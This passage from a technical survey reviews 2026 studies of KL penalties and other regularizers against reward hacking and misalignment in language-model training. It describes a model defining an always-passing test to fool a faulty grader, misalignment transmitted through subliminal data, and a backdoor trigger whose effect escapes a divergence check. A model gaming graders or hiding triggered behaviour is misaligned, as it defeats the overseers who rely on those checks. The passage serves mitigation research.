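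The pessimistic imitator also gives low probabilities to unfamiliar actions, but it can request help when it has no acceptable action. Rudner and colleagues' neural networks instead put nearly all their probability on a single action, which may be bad.

### KL penalties in practice

Despite these weaknesses, KL penalties can prevent a lot of bad behavior. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could get full marks by defining its own test function that always passed. They compared two KL penalties, both with a coefficient of 0.05. The ordinary one measures divergence from the initial model under the programming prompt used in training. The other, persona-preserving regularization, measures it only when the model has no system prompt. The table shows results under the training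 prompt.

| Training | Reward hacking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving KL | 0.2% | 44.2% |

Both penalties almost eliminated the exploit, but the ordinary one also removed most of the accuracy gain. The accuracy differences are uncertain because results without a penalty varied by about six points between runs.

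The ordinary penalty more likely worked by keeping the model from discovering the exploit during its 200 updates than by outweighing the exploit's reward. Zhao, Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own method. The exploit scored 3 points more than a failed solution, so at a coefficient of 0.05 the ideal tuned model could multiply the exploit's odds by $e^{60}$. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the figure but probably not the conclusion. Longer training might therefore bring the exploit back.

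*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) studies misalignment that passes from one model to another through harmless-looking data. A teacher model with a malicious system prompt generated number sequences, and a student trained on them gave misaligned answers to 29.6% of unrelated questions. A KL penalty, presumably measured against the student before this training, reduced the rate to 20.1% at a coefficient of 1, 9.9% at 2 and 3.6% at 5. Accuracy on the number task fell by 3.5, 8.8 and 12.3 percentage points respectively. Penalizing movement only along a direction associated with the malicious trait reduced misalignment to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy, but this method requires developers to know which trait to look for.

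In other experiments, the penalty didn't help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from a weak judge, with KL coefficients from 0 to 0.1 and the original policy as the reference. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every coefficient. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a penalty was harmful. Training without a penalty had made exploits less common among the answers that the grader accepted. Raising the coefficient to 0.3 returned the model to the base model's mix of good answers and exploits, and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

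Where a penalty applies can matter as much as its strength. *Shape it Up!* compares ways to fine-tune a small safety-trained model on a mixture of math problems, harmful examples and safe ones. With a heavy KL penalty on the first five tokens of each response, the model had 8.0% accuracy on grade-school math, and a judge rated 77.5% of its responses to harmful requests as safe. Applying the penalty mainly to passages that a guardrail model flagged as unsafe resulted in 35.1% accuracy and 97.5% safe responses. Both penalties measured divergence from the model before fine-tuning.

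Changing the divergence has worked less well. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. In Rudner and colleagues' robot tasks, methods that used other divergences did worse than one that used KL with a Gaussian process, though the methods also differed in other ways.

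*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes large gradients rather than distance between policies. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the model matter less and the reward model tends to be more accurate. The method did better than a KL penalty in several language model experiments. Periodically replacing the reference model with the current one had a similar effect on the reward model's accuracy. But a small divergence then no longer means that the model is close to the original, as with Safe RLHF's successive rounds.

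A small divergence can also mislead, depending on which prompts developers use to measure it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, with a random code string in the system prompt as a trigger. They penalized divergence from the initial model only when there was no system prompt. Across other prompts, this reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 49.3% to 4.6%. With the trigger, the rate was 61.3%, about the same as without the penalty.
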